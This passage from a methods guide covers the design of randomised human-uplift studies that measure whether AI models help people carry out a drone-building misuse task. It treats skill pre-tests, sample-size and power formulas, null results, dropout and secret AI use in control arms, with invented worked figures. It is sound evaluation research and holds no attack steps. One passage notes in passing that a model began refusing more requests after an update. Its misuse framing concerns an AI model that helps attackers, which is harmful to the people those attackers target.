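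Programming tests are easier to find. The web page Siegmund, *Measuring Programming Experience*, offers the questionnaire and tasks from the student experiment for download (Siegmund is Feigenspan's later name). They are free to use, but the tasks are in Java, which would put people who know only Python at a disadvantage. The tasks also test mostly reading code, while a drone builder has to write or adapt it. The correlations in the table show how well people's answers predicted their scores on tasks like these, and nobody in those studies had to write navigation software.

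Five short programs to read and one to repair would be enough for a brief test. The difficulty should vary widely. In the test by Peitek and colleagues, everyone solved the easiest program and only 14% solved the hardest. One or two problems that hardly anyone can finish keep strong programmers from all getting full marks. Feigenspan and colleagues did this, and none of their 128 students solved more than eight of the ten tasks.

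### AI literacy

Someone can program well but be bad at getting help from a chatbot, so researchers should score AI literacy separately. In Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, one practitioner argues that a study of people who have never used generative AI won't find much uplift, because they don't know how to use it. In the practitioner's view, the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. This is only one expert's judgement, but it fits the earlier finding that students who were better at prompting ChatGPT and checking its answers gained more from it.

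How often someone uses AI is a poor measure of this skill, because a person can use a chatbot daily just to write emails. A ten-minute task would measure it more directly. Participants could use a chatbot to solve a puzzle unrelated to drones, for which asking the chatbot the obvious question tends to produce a wrong answer. Researchers would score whether participants notice the error and what they do next. They would have to test the puzzle on each new model, since a better model might answer correctly.

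The practitioners described several ways to deal with differences in AI literacy, and the result means something different under each. Suppose AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points among people who rarely use it and by 30 among people who use it well, and half the participants are in each group.

- If researchers balance the arms, so that each has the same mix, the measured uplift is about 20 points. That figure applies to people with this mix of skills.
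- If they recruit only people who already use AI well, they measure about 30 points, but only for such people.
- If they train everyone first, they might also measure up to 30 points, depending on how well the training works. This estimates what the model could do for people once they have learned to use it.

Paskov and colleagues quote another practitioner who says that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with AI now from how well they would do after a few more years of practice. Balancing skill across the study's arms is suitable for measuring current performance if the participants' mix of skills resembles the target population's. Researchers who want to estimate future performance can train the participants, although a course of a few hours is a weak substitute for years of practice.

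All participants should take the training course before random assignment, as in the biology trial with 153 novices. If only the AI arm takes the course, the study measures the effect of the model and the course together. However, training the control arm gives its members more reason to use a chatbot at home.

### Eligibility, random assignment and adjustment

Test scores help researchers apply minimum and maximum skill limits for entry. For drone studies, a test may be fairer to hobbyists than coursework rules like those in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, because hobbyists often have the skill without having taken the courses. But applicants close to a cut-off can land on either side of it by luck, so a team should check their work history before turning them away.

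Researchers can also use skill scores to make random assignment more even. Suppose eight of 40 participants are strong programmers. If a coin toss decides each person's arm, there is about a 29% chance that at least six of the eight end up in the same arm. Researchers can prevent this by grouping people into skill bands and randomly assigning half of each band to each arm, which puts four strong programmers in each arm.

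This works only with a small number of bands. Sorting people into three levels on each of the four kinds of skill would create 81 combinations, and in a study of 100 people, most of them would contain one person or nobody. It is better to base the bands on the skill most likely to determine who finishes, which is probably programming for hobbyists who start with a working drone.

Adjusting the analysis can reduce the number of participants a study needs. Some people do better than others in either arm because they were more skilled to begin with, and this variation makes the effect of AI harder to see. If researchers know everyone's earlier score, they can compare each person's result with what that score predicts. For a continuous outcome, such as hours to finish, and a pre-test that has a correlation of $r$ with it,

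$$\text{participants needed with adjustment} = (1 - r^2) \times \text{participants needed without it}.$$

The table applies this to a study that would otherwise need 200 people.

| Correlation between pre-test and outcome | Participants needed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 196 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 182 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 128 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 72 | 64% |

A pre-test with a correlation of 0.6 is therefore 16 times as useful as one with a correlation of 0.15, even though the correlation is only four times as high. If a study measures skill only by years of experience, adjusting for it may barely reduce the number of participants needed. Adjustment usually helps less when the outcome is pass-or-fail. Researchers should also choose the adjustment before they see the results, so that they can't try several and report the one that makes AI look most or least helpful.

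### Tests that teach the task

A pre-test can change the skill it measures. If the programming test involves finding a coloured shape in a picture, participants have practised recognising the mat before the study begins. A quiz about autopilots can teach novices which terms to search for. Both arms get the same practice, so the comparison stays fair, but the results apply to people who have taken the pre-test. If the practice helps the control arm more, the study will underestimate the uplift for people who haven't taken it.

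The simplest way to keep a pre-test from preparing participants for the study is to test the same skills with different content. The programming test could involve sorting numbers, and the soldering exercise could use a lamp. Staff shouldn't tell participants which answers were right or let them keep the questions. A team still worried that the pre-test helps participants could give it to a random half of them and see whether the other half does worse in the study, but then half the participants would have no scores to adjust for.

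### People who misstate their experience

Some applicants may exaggerate their experience to qualify as professionals, and others may hide it to qualify as novices. A work-sample test is much better at catching exaggeration than concealment, because applicants can't fake a good solder joint in front of a supervisor but can deliberately make a bad one. Researchers can therefore rely on tests to enforce a minimum skill level, but to enforce a maximum they still need the work histories and interviews suggested for novices.

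Advertisements should not state the exact rule for qualifying, and everyone who takes the tests should be paid the same whether or not they qualify. Feigenspan and colleagues recommend including several questions that the same person would normally answer similarly, since contradictions suggest dishonesty. Researchers should talk again with anyone who reports 20 builds but can't name anything they have repaired.

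### Scores that are too coarse

Many experience scales can't separate the people a drone study needs to compare. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of drone pilots that used a five-level scale, from no experience to competitive racing. About 97% of the participants chose one of the two lowest levels. The researchers found no significant difference between their three groups, but people at the same level may still have differed a lot.

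The opposite problem is likely with hobbyists and professionals, because nearly all of them could choose the top levels or score close to 40 on the basic NIST test. Recording times helps tell them apart, since one person with full marks may have taken four minutes and another nine. A team could also give these cohorts a harder piloting test instead of the basic one and add a more difficult programming problem.

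### A one-hour test

The following plan combines these instruments in an hour of testing. A session would take closer to 90 minutes with instructions and breaks.

| Minutes | Part | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Questions about builds, jobs, flying, gaming and skill compared with peers | Answers and contradictions |
| 12 | Soldering a practice board and finding a fault in another | Working joints, fault found, time |
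| 12 | Basic NIST test on a simulator, after two minutes of practice | Points out of 40, time |
| 8 | Autopilot quiz | Correct answers |
| 13 | Five short programs to read and one to repair | Correct answers, time |
| 10 | Puzzle to solve with a chatbot | Final answer, errors noticed |

The chatbot part comes last so that nobody can use the chatbot on the other parts. Staff should keep the scores separate instead of adding them up.

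Suppose that three people apply to join the hobbyist cohort and get these invented results.

| Applicant | Drones reported | Soldering (of 10) | Piloting (of 40) | Autopilot (of 8) | Programming (of 6) | AI puzzle (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9 | 38 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 36 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 15 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

A and B both qualify but belong in different programming bands. C's soldering and piloting don't fit the claim to have built 15 drones. C may have exaggerated, had a lot of help or been nervous, so the team should ask to see photographs and talk through one of the builds with C before deciding.

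A pilot study in which unaided people take the tests and then attempt the task would show how well the scores predict performance. The estimate would be rough, since a correlation of 0.6 among 30 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8. But the tests would save money even if the correlation were only 0.3. Testing 200 people for an hour at $25 each would cost $5,000 in wages, and a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the sample by 18 people. In a study as long as the biology trial, where each participant would cost about $3,900 in wages, that reduction would save about $70,000.

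## How many participants a study needs

The number of participants a study needs depends mainly on how much AI helps and how often people succeed without it. A study that is too small can miss a real benefit and make a risky model look harmless. Adjusting for pre-test scores reduces the number needed, but how much AI helps usually matters more.

### Calculating the size of each arm

Even if a model made no difference, one group would usually have a few more successes than the other by luck. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when luck would rarely produce one that large. At the usual 5% level, about one study in 20 would find a significant difference even if the model were useless. Most researchers plan for 80% statistical power, which means they accept a one-in-five chance of missing the effect they are looking for if it exists.

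Let $p_1$ be the success rate without AI and $p_2$ the rate with it. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula that works out as follows for 80% power at the 5% level:

$$\text{participants per arm} = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The multiplier 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.842)^2$. The 1.96 keeps the false-positive rate to 5%, and the 0.842 gives 80% power. With the values in *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, the multiplier becomes about 10.5 for 90% power and 13 for 95% power.

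The table applies the formula to the invented results for the harmless task.

| Cohort (invented results) | Success without and with AI | Per arm for 80% power | Per arm for 95% power | Power with 55 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete novices | 2%, 8% | 204 | 337 | 31% |
| Engineering students | 20%, 45% | 52 | 85 | 83% |
| Hobbyist FPV builders | 40%, 60% | 95 | 156 | 57% |
| Professional robotics engineers | 95%, 97% | 1,504 | 2,489 | 8% |

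The formula divides by the square of the uplift, so halving the uplift roughly quadruples the number of participants. This is why a study of professionals, whose uplift is two points, needs 29 times as many participants as a study of students.

The last column shows what a typical study could detect. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, or 55 per arm. That is enough only for a study of students. Among hobbyists, a study of that size would miss a 20-point uplift more than 40% of the time. A study of professionals would need over 3,000 people, and only three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000.

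The formula underestimates how many participants a study needs when very few people succeed or very few fail. With 55 novices per arm, Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts, would detect their uplift only about 12% of the time. A standard correction for small counts raises the number needed for 80% power to about 236 per arm for novices and 59 per arm for students, so 55 is borderline even for students.

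### Choosing the effect and the error rates

Researchers have to put an uplift into the formula before they have measured one, and taking it from a pilot study is risky. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot that shows why. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no wet-lab experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each could try twice, and an expert helped people who got stuck.

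| How the pilot counts success | With ChatGPT | Without | Per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 79 |
| A later test found the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 95 |

Results from the same ten people could therefore justify a main study of 40 participants or one of 190. If ChatGPT had no effect, a gap at least as wide as the one on the first attempt would still appear by chance about half the time.

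Naqvi and colleagues recommend using pilots to estimate recruitment, dropout and how much results vary, and designing the study to detect the smallest difference that would matter. In a misuse study, choosing that difference means judging harm. Suppose that 1,000 people might try to build a drone and that 50 extra successes would justify stronger safeguards. The study then has to detect an uplift of five percentage points. That takes 266 people per arm from the novices' baseline success rate of 2%, but 1,092 from the students' 20%, because results vary more when the success rate is closer to 50%.

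*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting. That threshold could work for novices, whose success rate would go from 2% to 10%, but not for hobbyists, who already succeed 40% of the time and can't exceed 100%. A threshold in percentage points makes sense for every cohort.

Researchers also disagree about which error is more important to avoid. The usual 80% power and 5% significance level imply that a false positive is about four times as serious as a missed effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should reverse this priority, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false positive, and they ask for at least 95% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more emphasis on avoiding false positives, which could set bad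 precedents in a young field, and recommends a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5%.

Meeting both demands would require 130 students per arm, about 2.5 times as many. If the budget can't cover that, 95% power at the 5% level seems the better choice for a misuse study. A false alarm may lead to a repeat study or an unnecessary safeguard, and both are easier to undo than the release of a model that helps attackers. The stricter significance level makes more sense for a company that wants to advertise how much its model helps people.

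### What a null result permits

If 30 novices try the build with AI and none of them finishes, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. A rate of 9.5% would produce 30 failures in a row about 5% of the time. When nobody succeeds, dividing three by the number of participants gives the approximate upper limit on the success rate. To show that the rate is probably below 1%, a team would need about 300 participants, all of whom fail.

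A study can also find no significant uplift without ruling out a large one. If 10 of 52 students finish without AI and 12 of 52 finish with it, the measured uplift is about four points, which is far from significant. But the 95% interval runs from about −12 to 20 points, so AI might have doubled the success rate.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for this situation. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and claim to have ruled it out only if the data exclude effects that large. A safety study mainly needs to show that the uplift is below an upper limit. If AI made no difference and 20% of students finished in each arm, a study would need about 198 students per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of ten points or more (at the 5% level). Ruling out five points would take about 792. Showing that a model is harmless therefore takes many more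 students than showing that it provides a large uplift, which needs only 52 per arm.

McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to state what their experiment does and doesn't have the power to show. In this example, the researchers might report that the study could detect a 25-point uplift but couldn't rule out a ten-point one. Even in a large study, a null result applies only to the pathway that participants took. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on others. If AI fails to help people write vision software, for example, it might still help them set up free autopilot software that needs no camera.

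### A rule of thumb based on persistence

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes a different way to choose the sample size. The number of people in the AI arm should be about one divided by the probability that an attacker would stop using the AI after a recent failure. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up on the AI after each failure, the arm should have at least 100 people, because the study should be able to detect success that occurs about 1% of the time.

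There is some sense in this. Write $s$ for the chance that one attempt succeeds and $q$ for the chance of giving up after a failure. If both stay the same from one attempt to the next, then

$$\text{chance of eventual success} = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)q}.$$

If an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt and a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they eventually succeed about half the time. If the chance of giving up is 20%, they succeed less than 5% of the time. So a success rate that looks negligible in a study can matter a great deal if attackers are persistent.

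The rule is less convincing as a way to choose the number of participants. If 1% of attempts succeed, 100 people have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and raising that to 95% would take 299 people. One success in the AI arm also isn't evidence of uplift, because someone in the control arm might have succeeded too. Even if nobody could succeed without AI, a study would need nearly 800 people per arm for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% success rate in the AI arm from zero in the control arm.

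The rule also treats 100 people trying once as a substitute for one person trying 100 times. A drone builder who learns from crashes may do much better on the tenth attempt than on the first, while another might repeat the same wiring mistake ten times. Letting participants in both arms make several attempts would give better evidence about persistence than adding people who try only once.

The paper describes its rule as only a reasonable starting point. It suggests that uplift studies perhaps shouldn't aim for statistical power at all, because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation, and it recommends detailed description instead. Small studies are good at finding common problems. In early trials for the pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. If a problem affects 30% of users, a study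 of five people has an 83% chance of revealing it. However, five people are too few to measure how much a model changes the success rate. Variation between people is a reason to use larger randomised arms, where researchers can still watch what participants do.

### Teams and clubs

A drone study that measures whether whole teams succeed, as Project Fetch did, gets only one result per team, however many people take part, so it is very hard to give it enough statistical power. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a RAND study that randomly assigned 15 red-team cells, groups that plan an attack as an adversary might, to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from 2023. Plans made with and without the model didn't differ significantly in viability. But even if all 15 cells belonged in a single comparison,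 a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.6 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call a difference half that size large, so the study was only weak evidence that the models didn't help.

Teams are still the right choice when the worry is organised groups. If teams of four had the students' success rates, a study would need 52 teams per arm, or 416 people across both arms. Researchers studying people who act alone should have participants work separately.

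Sometimes people work in teams but each produces a separate result, such as a drone of their own. Teammates' results will still tend to resemble one another, because they share advice and mistakes. Statisticians measure this with the intracluster correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if teammates are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always get the same result. For teams of $m$ people, the sample has to grow by a factor of

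$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With teams of four and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so the students' arm needs 99 people instead of 52, which rounds up to 25 full teams. With a correlation of 1, the factor is 4, and each arm again needs 52 teams.

The same formula applies when researchers assign whole flying clubs to one arm of a study to stop members sharing answers. According to Naqvi and colleagues, correlations within teaching programmes and clinical sites typically range from 0.01 to 0.10. With 20 people per club and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so loosely connected clubs can raise the number of participants needed by as much as close-knit teams of four. It is better to recruit more clubs than more members from each club, because at a correlation of 0.05 even a huge club provides no more information than 20 unrelated people.

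### Comparing cohorts

A study of whether AI helps one cohort more than another needs a larger sample than a study of whether AI helps at all. If half the participants are in each cohort, each cohort's estimated uplift has twice the variance of the estimate from the full sample. The variance of the difference between the two estimates is the sum of their variances, or about four times that of the full-sample estimate. Detecting a difference as large as the average uplift therefore takes about four times as many participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same factor.

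Differences between cohorts are often smaller than the uplifts themselves, which makes the problem worse. Write $V_k$ for $p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$ in cohort $k$ and $U_k$ for its uplift. For 80% power,

$$\text{participants per arm in each cohort} = 7.85 \times \frac{V_a + V_b}{(U_a - U_b)^2}.$$

In the invented results, students gain 19 points more than novices. Detecting this difference takes 109 people per arm in each cohort, or 436 in total. Students gain only five points more than hobbyists, and detecting that difference would take over 11,000 people.

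Testing each cohort separately doesn't avoid this. Suppose AI helps hobbyists almost as much as it helps students, and a study has 55 students and 55 hobbyists in each arm. In about 35% of such studies, the result would be significant for students but not for hobbyists, and readers might wrongly conclude that AI helps only students. To claim that two uplifts differ, a team has to test the difference directly.

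Spreading a typical sample over all four cohorts is even worse. With about 14 people per arm in each cohort, the chance of detecting the students' uplift would fall from 83% to about 31%. A positive result would be significant only if the AI arm had at least four more successes than the control arm, a gap of 29 points, so any such result would exaggerate the true uplift of 25 points.

### Ways to save participants

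A study can detect the same effect with fewer people if it scores progress through the build instead of only pass or fail. The table assumes that progress scores follow a bell curve, that AI raises everyone's score by the same amount, and that people above a certain score finish the build.

| Cohort (invented results) | Per arm with pass or fail | Per arm with a progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete novices | 204 | 38 |
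| Engineering students | 52 | 31 |
| Hobbyist FPV builders | 95 | 62 |
| Professional robotics engineers | 1,504 | 283 |

The reduction in the number of participants needed is largest when nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone passes, because pass-or-fail scores then miss the most differences in performance. The reduction is also least certain in these cases, because AI may help novices mainly with the early steps, as the biology trial suggests.

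A related idea in the Los Alamos paper is to divide the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. A novice who couldn't assemble the airframe would get a finished one and go on to the autopilot. Every participant then supplies a result for every segment. But someone who needed a replacement airframe hasn't completed the whole build, so researchers should record that result separately.

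Crossover designs need fewer participants because the same people work both with and without AI. If two measurements of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, a study can detect a medium-sized effect with about 34 people instead of 126. But people who build with AI first will still know what they learned from it when they build without it.

Researchers can avoid part of that problem by always having participants work without AI first. The Amazon and Nemesys team had one group write a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second. The team analysed these revisions separately from plans written from scratch, which is sensible because improving a plan is a different task from writing one. But the group that never had the model didn't take part on the second day, so some of the improvement may have come from having another day to work.

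A drone study could use the same order to test whether AI helps people who are stuck to finish. After the deadline, researchers would give extra time to all the control participants who hadn't finished, and give the model to a randomly chosen half of them. This would provide more information from people the researchers had already recruited and trained. It wouldn't measure how much AI helps someone who has it from the beginning.

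### A staged study

In the running example, testing all four cohorts with 80% power for each would take about 3,710 participants. Researchers can recruit far fewer by running the study in stages and first finding out which cohorts are worth testing.

In the first stage, a small group of experts shows that the task is possible in the time allowed. In the second, unaided people from one or two promising cohorts attempt the build. Naqvi and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb of 12 people per group for pilots, but that number is for estimating how much results vary. Twelve people can reveal confusing instructions or a task that everyone finishes, but they are too few to show whether a task is merely hard. If none of the 12 succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22%. If none of 30 succeeds, the limit is just under 10%, which is a better basis for deciding whether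 to make the task easier.

The third stage is the randomised comparison, with each cohort large enough to analyse separately. The student and hobbyist cohorts would need 294 people in total for 80% power, or 482 for 95%. The team should set the sample size before the comparison starts and exclude the pilot participants from it. If researchers keep checking the results and stop as soon as a difference becomes significant, the false-positive rate will rise above 5%.

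A team short of money could test one cohort now and the other a year later, but the developer might update or withdraw the model in the meantime. A difference between the cohorts could then come from the model instead of the people. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. If the team wants to compare the two cohorts, it should test them at the same time with the same version of the model.

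## What dropout and refusal do to the results

The sample sizes above assume that everyone who joins a study finishes it and works as instructed. In a build that takes weeks, some participants will drop out, and some members of the control arm will secretly use AI. Other people will refuse to join because they might have to work without AI.

| What people do | What happens to the comparison | Likely error in the measured uplift |
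|---|---|---|
| Refuse to join in case they have to work without AI | The arms stay comparable, but keen AI users are missing | Too low, if keen users gain most |
| Quit during the build | The people who remain in one arm may differ from those in the other | Too high or too low, depending on who quits and how researchers count them |
| Use AI in the control arm | The control arm gets some of the benefit | Too low |

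### Developers who won't work without AI

Refusal badly weakened METR's second trial with software developers. In February 2026, METR announced that the trial was giving an unreliable signal and that it would change the design. The main reason was that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR doesn't say how many declined, but 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

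Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR thinks the missing people and tasks are the ones that AI would have sped up most, so its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. That seems likely, but the argument relies on developers' expectations, which were badly wrong in METR's original trial. METR had also cut the pay, so it can't tell how much of the refusal was due to the pay cut.

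METR is considering several changes to its experiments, including making them shorter and more intensive, raising pay and giving everyone a fixed task. A drone study would already have a fixed task, so participants couldn't hold back the parts that AI does best. But a study of the whole build has to assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, and METR expects that design to deter even more developers. An engineer who would agree to work without AI for an afternoon may refuse to do so for a month.

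In the earlier example of AI literacy, the uplift was 10 points for people who rarely use AI and 30 for people who use it well, for an average of 20. If half of the skilled users refuse to join, the study will measure about 17. Random assignment can't correct this, because the people who refused are in neither arm.

Researchers can at least ask everyone who declines how often they use AI and why they said no. They could also promise the control arm free access to the model after the study. Or they could let the control arm use an older model, which should make refusal less common among students and engineers who use AI every day. The study would then measure how much more the new model helps than the old one, which is useful to know but different from how much the new model helps compared with no AI.

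Daily AI users who do join may give up sooner if they are assigned to the control arm. In a reading experiment with 168 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI and then lost it solved an average of 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for people who never had it. Those who lost AI also skipped more problems. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found that people who had used AI for a business task did no worse on follow-up questions without it than people who had done the task unaided. Both experiments tested brief AI use, so neither is good evidence about an engineer who has relied on AI for years.

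### Secret AI use in the control arm

In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 76 people in the control arm (5%) admitted to using AI, none of them in more than a quarter of the sessions. The team had blocked AI tools on the study's devices, which probably reduced cheating, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

Large rewards for good work make cheating more tempting. In a business task set by Cruces and colleagues, participants in Argentina could earn gift cards worth about $18, or more than 15 hours' pay at the local minimum wage, for about 20 minutes' work. Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off in which rewards for performance imitate real motivation but also give the control arm a reason to cheat.

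Secret AI use in the control arm shrinks the measured uplift, just as sharing answers between arms does. Researchers can correct for it by dividing the measured uplift by the share of the control arm that didn't use AI, but only if they know that share and if the people who cheated gained as much from AI as everyone else would have.

Some practitioners remove participants who break the rules. This can create a new bias, because researchers can catch people using forbidden AI only in the control arm. Removing these people makes the uplift look smaller if they were struggling, since the remaining control arm is stronger, and larger if they were unusually determined. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and then check whether removing the rule-breakers changes the result. Hong and colleagues did this check, and their conclusions stayed the same.

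### How many people quit

The biology trial is the closest guide to dropout in a long drone build. Over eight weeks, 25 of its 153 participants (16%) quit or missed too many sessions, 12 from the control arm and 13 from the AI arm. The two arms reported similar levels of frustration, which may be why they lost similar numbers.

Even when study arms lose equal numbers of people, different kinds of people can leave each arm. The published averages imply that those who left the AI arm had scored an average of about 7 out of 30 for earlier laboratory experience, compared with 4.6 for those who stayed. Only about 11 people left that arm, so the difference could be due to chance.

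Dropout in other studies ranged from almost none to nearly half of participants. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes an exercise-coaching study in which 16 of 33 people dropped out before using all three versions of a chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two short online studies that lost 1% and 10% of participants after random assignment.

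People also drop out of hands-on engineering projects. In MIT's jet-engine contest, one of the seven teams withdrew within a week. Dropout rates from open online courses are a poor guide to a paid study, because people can register for a course out of curiosity and lose nothing by leaving. Between a sixth and a half of participants might drop out of a supervised drone study with decent pay, but this is a guess.

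Assigning people to arms as late as possible helps. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which asked people to attend five daily sessions, 234 of the 1,381 who completed the first survey (17%) never started the first session. The researchers had excluded 82 of them for signs of inattention and lost the other 152 for other reasons. A drone study could hold its safety training, skill tests and a practice weekend before assigning anyone. People who leave before assignment make the sample less representative, but they can't make the two arms different.

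### Counting the people who leave

Suppose a study has 60 people in each arm. Six leave the AI arm and 18 leave the control arm. By the deadline, 27 people with AI and 14 without it have a drone that completes the flight. The measured uplift depends on what researchers assume about the people who left.

| Treatment of dropouts | AI arm | Control arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 27 of 54 (50%) | 14 of 42 (33%) | 17 points |
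| Count them all as failures | 27 of 60 (45%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 22 points |
| Assume that only the control arm's dropouts would have succeeded | 27 of 60 (45%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | −8 points |
| Assume that only the AI arm's dropouts would have succeeded | 33 of 60 (55%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 32 points |

Comparing only the finishers gives up the benefit of random assignment. If people quit because they were doing badly, the control arm has lost more of its weakest members, so those who remain are stronger on average than the original 60. The difference between the arms is statistically significant if dropouts count as failures but not if researchers leave them out.

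An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in their original arm, whether or not they finished the study. If the question is how many people have a working drone by the deadline, counting dropouts as failures is accurate, provided that they didn't finish one at home. If the question is how many would have succeeded had they all kept trying, counting dropouts as failures means assuming that they would still have failed.

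The last two rows of the table set limits on the answer to that second question. Write $s_A$ and $s_C$ for the shares of the AI and control arms that succeeded, and $d_A$ and $d_C$ for the shares that left. Then

$$s_A - (s_C + d_C) \;\le\; \text{uplift if everyone had stayed} \;\le\; (s_A + d_A) - s_C.$$

The distance between the limits is $d_A + d_C$, or 40 points in this example, before allowing for chance. Even a trial with good retention can have wide limits. In the biology trial, they run from about −17 to 15 points for the main measure.

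These extremes are rarely plausible. For the uplift in the example to disappear, 13 of the 18 people who left the control arm would have had to succeed, and all six who left the AI arm would have had to fail. Only a third of the control arm's finishers succeeded. If dropouts would have done no better than the finishers in their own arm, the uplift lies between about 12 and 27 points. A study should publish both the extreme limits and a narrower range like this one, and state the assumption behind the narrower range.

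Dropout also increases the number of participants a study needs. In the running example, a study of students needs 52 people per arm to detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 45%. If a fifth of each arm leaves, regardless of ability, and they are counted as failures, the success rates fall to 16% and 36%, and the study needs 72 people per arm. Enrolling 65 per arm, which would leave 52 finishers, is therefore not enough. Hong and colleagues needed about 150 participants and aimed for 160 to allow for dropout, but enrolled 153.

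### Whether quitting is a result

There is a good argument for treating quitting as a result, because a participant who quits has failed to build a drone, as an attacker who gave up would have. If a model keeps people working when they would otherwise have quit, that is part of the uplift, and an analysis of only those who finished would miss some of it.

But volunteers also quit because they find a job, have exams or get bored. These reasons should be about equally common in both arms. In the worked example, if six people in each arm left for these reasons, the control arm's other 12 dropouts left because of something about working without AI. They may have been stuck, which is the kind of failure the study is trying to measure. They may also have been annoyed at being assigned to the control arm, a disappointment that an attacker without AI doesn't have.

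Attackers may also persist longer than volunteers. Al Bared, the doctoral student from Coventry, had six or seven months to work on his drone before police seized it. He may not be typical, because people who give up early are less likely to end up in court. But if attackers do keep going when volunteers would stop, counting every dropout as a failure could overstate the uplift. This would happen if the dropouts who would have succeeded by continuing were mainly in the control arm, where more people had quit.

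Recording why people left can narrow the range. Suppose that seven of the 18 people who left the control arm were stuck, and the other 11 had exams, new jobs or complaints about not having AI. In the AI arm, one was stuck and five left for other reasons. If researchers count only the stuck people as certain failures, the range narrows from between −8 and 32 points to between 3 and 30. Its lower limit is above zero, although chance could still account for a difference that small.

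People who drop out may say they were too busy when they were really stuck, so researchers shouldn't rely on an exit interview alone. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an online study that classified everyone who quit by the last page they had submitted. A drone study could record the last stage each person completed, when they last worked and whether their drone had just crashed. Someone who says they quit because of exams, but who stopped the day after a crash, may have had more than one reason.

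### Pay, bonuses and shorter tasks

The biology trial, which offered a completion bonus, lost 16% of its participants. The exercise-coaching study offered $60, paid dropouts in proportion to how long they had stayed, and lost almost half its participants. This is weak evidence that a completion bonus reduces dropout, because the studies differed in almost every other way and neither tested how its payments affected dropout. *Tailored to you* also paid a $4 bonus to people who finished all five sessions, but it had no comparison group without the bonus.

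A drone study could test this at little cost by offering a larger completion bonus to a random half of each arm. Participants who leave early should still receive their hourly pay, as participants in the biology trial did. A bonus so large that people feel unable to quit would be hard to justify, especially when the work involves soldering irons and spinning propellers.

If a study pays bonuses for milestones and AI helps people reach them, the AI arm will earn more and have a stronger reason to stay. The study would then partly measure the effect of the extra money. Cruces and colleagues avoided unequal rewards by ranking participants only against others in the same arm and education group. A drone study could do the same and explain this at the start, so that nobody in the control arm expects to earn less for lacking AI. Paying for attendance and a completed work log would be simpler and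 would give people less reason to cheat.

Shorter tasks should reduce dropout, and METR expects them to improve compliance too, but a two-day task can't show whether someone would finish a two-month build. A reasonable compromise is to divide the build into week-long blocks and record a result at the end of each, so that a person who leaves in week four still contributes three weeks of data.

The cohorts will probably leave for different reasons, though nobody seems to have compared those reasons. Novices seem most likely to quit early, when nothing works yet, so the first stage shouldn't hold them up for long. In the biology trial, so few people passed the opening exercise that the organisers added an easier standard on the second day and let anyone who still hadn't met it move on after ten days. Students are more likely to leave around exams, so a summer study should lose fewer of them.

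Hobbyists may stay because they enjoy the work, but they could drop out if their drone is badly damaged and the team doesn't supply spares. Members of the same club may also leave together. Engineers are likely to put paid work first and may be the least willing to give up AI. Researchers could let them choose their own hours, and should tell them before they enrol how long they might have to work without AI.
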